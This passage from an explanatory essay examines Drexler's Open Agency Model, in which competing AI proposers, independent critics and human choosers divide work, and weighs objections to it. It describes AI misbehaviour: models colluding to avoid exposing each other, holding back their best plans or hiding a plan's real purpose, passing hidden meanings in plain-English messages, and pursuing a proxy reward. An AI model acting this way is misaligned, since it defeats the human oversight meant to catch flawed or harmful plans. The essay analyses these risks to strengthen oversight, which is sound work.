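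An AI that cares about the result can have a similar problem. If the developers of a coding assistant reward it whenever the invoices on a test page show the right dates, it might come to care about making dates look right on that page, and it would then pursue the wrong goal without having to fool anyone. Defenders of this approach respond that the goals don't have to be perfect, because an AI has no reason to hunt for errors in its own goals, whereas a reviewer has to withstand a deliberate search for errors in their judgment. Critics doubt this, since an AI that pushes hard for efficiency will keep running into cases where its idea of a correct invoice differs from the developers' idea.

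Neither side has shown which kind of error would be smaller in a powerful system. But the argument against aiming at evaluations does seem right that a reviewer, like a test held back from training, is more reliable if their approval never shaped the generator. This is a reason to have the options on a menu checked by someone other than the people or models that supplied the training ratings.

### Many proposers and independent critics

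Eric Drexler, who is best known for early work on nanotechnology, has developed the most detailed case for letting AI systems propose and people choose. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), argues that large tasks don't require a single AI that plans and acts. Different systems can divide the work in roughly this way:

1. Several generative models compete to propose plans, most of which nobody uses.
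2. Other models look for problems in the plans and compare them.
3. People choose a plan with the help of these assessments.
4. Specialized systems carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule.
5. Further systems monitor progress and report to people, who can revise the plan.

In *Role Architectures*, a follow-up, Drexler writes that "choice is a human function, supported by AI-enabled evaluation and explanation". He compares this to how organizations already build factories and develop drugs, where no single employee plans, approves, carries out and audits the project.

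The arrangement addresses several of the problems above. Competing proposers have the same effect as a second school board, since each can offer something better than the other's most self-serving plan. Critics help people verify what they are choosing, and delegated search depends on that verification. Small steps make it harder for a plan to succeed by hiding its harm until the end. Because one system writes the plan and others carry it out, the plan must be in a form that people can at least inspect. Drexler suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations.

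One commenter on the proposal doubted that people could choose quickly enough, for example to stop a hostile AI. Another replied that software could evaluate the options, so the arrangement could run in real time on perhaps 10 to 20 times as much hardware. But people would then no longer make most of the choices. Drexler would leave fast, narrow tasks such as driving to single agents and use the arrangement for projects that take months or years. That seems reasonable for a factory, where spending a week choosing between plans does little harm. It leaves out tasks that are both fast and important, such as defending a network during an attack.

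Competing proposers don't protect anyone if they collude. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, in which Drexler reprints part of an earlier technical report, lists conditions that make collusion harder. It is harder when there are many systems with different histories and opposing objectives, and when those systems have few ways to communicate, make one decision at a time without a record of earlier ones, and know little about the wider situation. It also helps if a single honest system is enough to expose the others.

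Skeptics answer that systems much more capable than people wouldn't need to exchange messages to collude. Each could predict what the others would do, and all of them might do better by cooperating than by exposing each other, whatever their goals. Drexler replies that this makes collusion possible but not inevitable, and that designers can choose conditions that work against it. Nobody has settled this question for systems far beyond human ability. For weaker systems, Drexler's conditions look sensible and fairly easy to set up.

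Critics that share mistakes can do much of the same damage as critics that collude. Suppose 20 critics examine a plan with a hidden flaw, and each has only a 10% chance of reporting it. If they are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one does. If their errors overlap so much that together they are only as useful as two independent critics, as in some of the panels of AI judges described earlier, the chance is 19%. Acting on a single critic's objection also leads to false alarms. If each of 20 independent critics wrongly objects to 5% of sound plans, 64% of sound plans will draw at least one objection, and people will have to work out which objections to take seriously.

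**Hidden competence.** Drexler stresses that dividing the work doesn't mean using weak systems. Any role could go to a very capable model that might be able to do much more than the role requires. Such a model could hold back its best plans, or write a plan whose real purpose its readers would miss. Selection by people does little to prevent this. A commenter calculated that even choosing one proposal out of four billion provides only 32 bits of selection, while a serious proposal contains thousands of bits, so most of what makes it good or bad comes from the model that wrote it. The commenter recommended putting less effort into selection and more into feedback over many rounds.

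Models might also pass information to each other in ways that people can't read. In the comments on *Role Architectures*, Drexler agreed that even messages in plain English could carry hidden meanings, and that it would be unwise to rely on other AI systems to decode them. He would accept unreadable messages while models are drafting proposals, because a finished plan has to specify concrete actions. This gives some protection, but a concrete action can still be hard to understand, as with "run this program", the kind of step that worried Armstrong.

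Drexler's best reply to all these objections is probably that the arrangement doesn't need every part to work. If each step has limited stakes and people can revise the plan afterwards, they can survive some bad proposals and missed flaws. The reply is much weaker for plans that include a step nobody can undo.

A proposer can also come to behave as if it had aims, even if neither its designers nor its training gave it any. Drexler points out that people keep using, copying and building on the systems whose results appeal to them, so those systems spread, much as farmers spread the crops that people want, including tobacco as well as corn. If a company keeps only the assistants whose menus its staff accept, it will end up with assistants that are good at getting their menus accepted. Some will be good at this because their options are better, but the company can find out which ones only by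 checking how the accepted options turned out.
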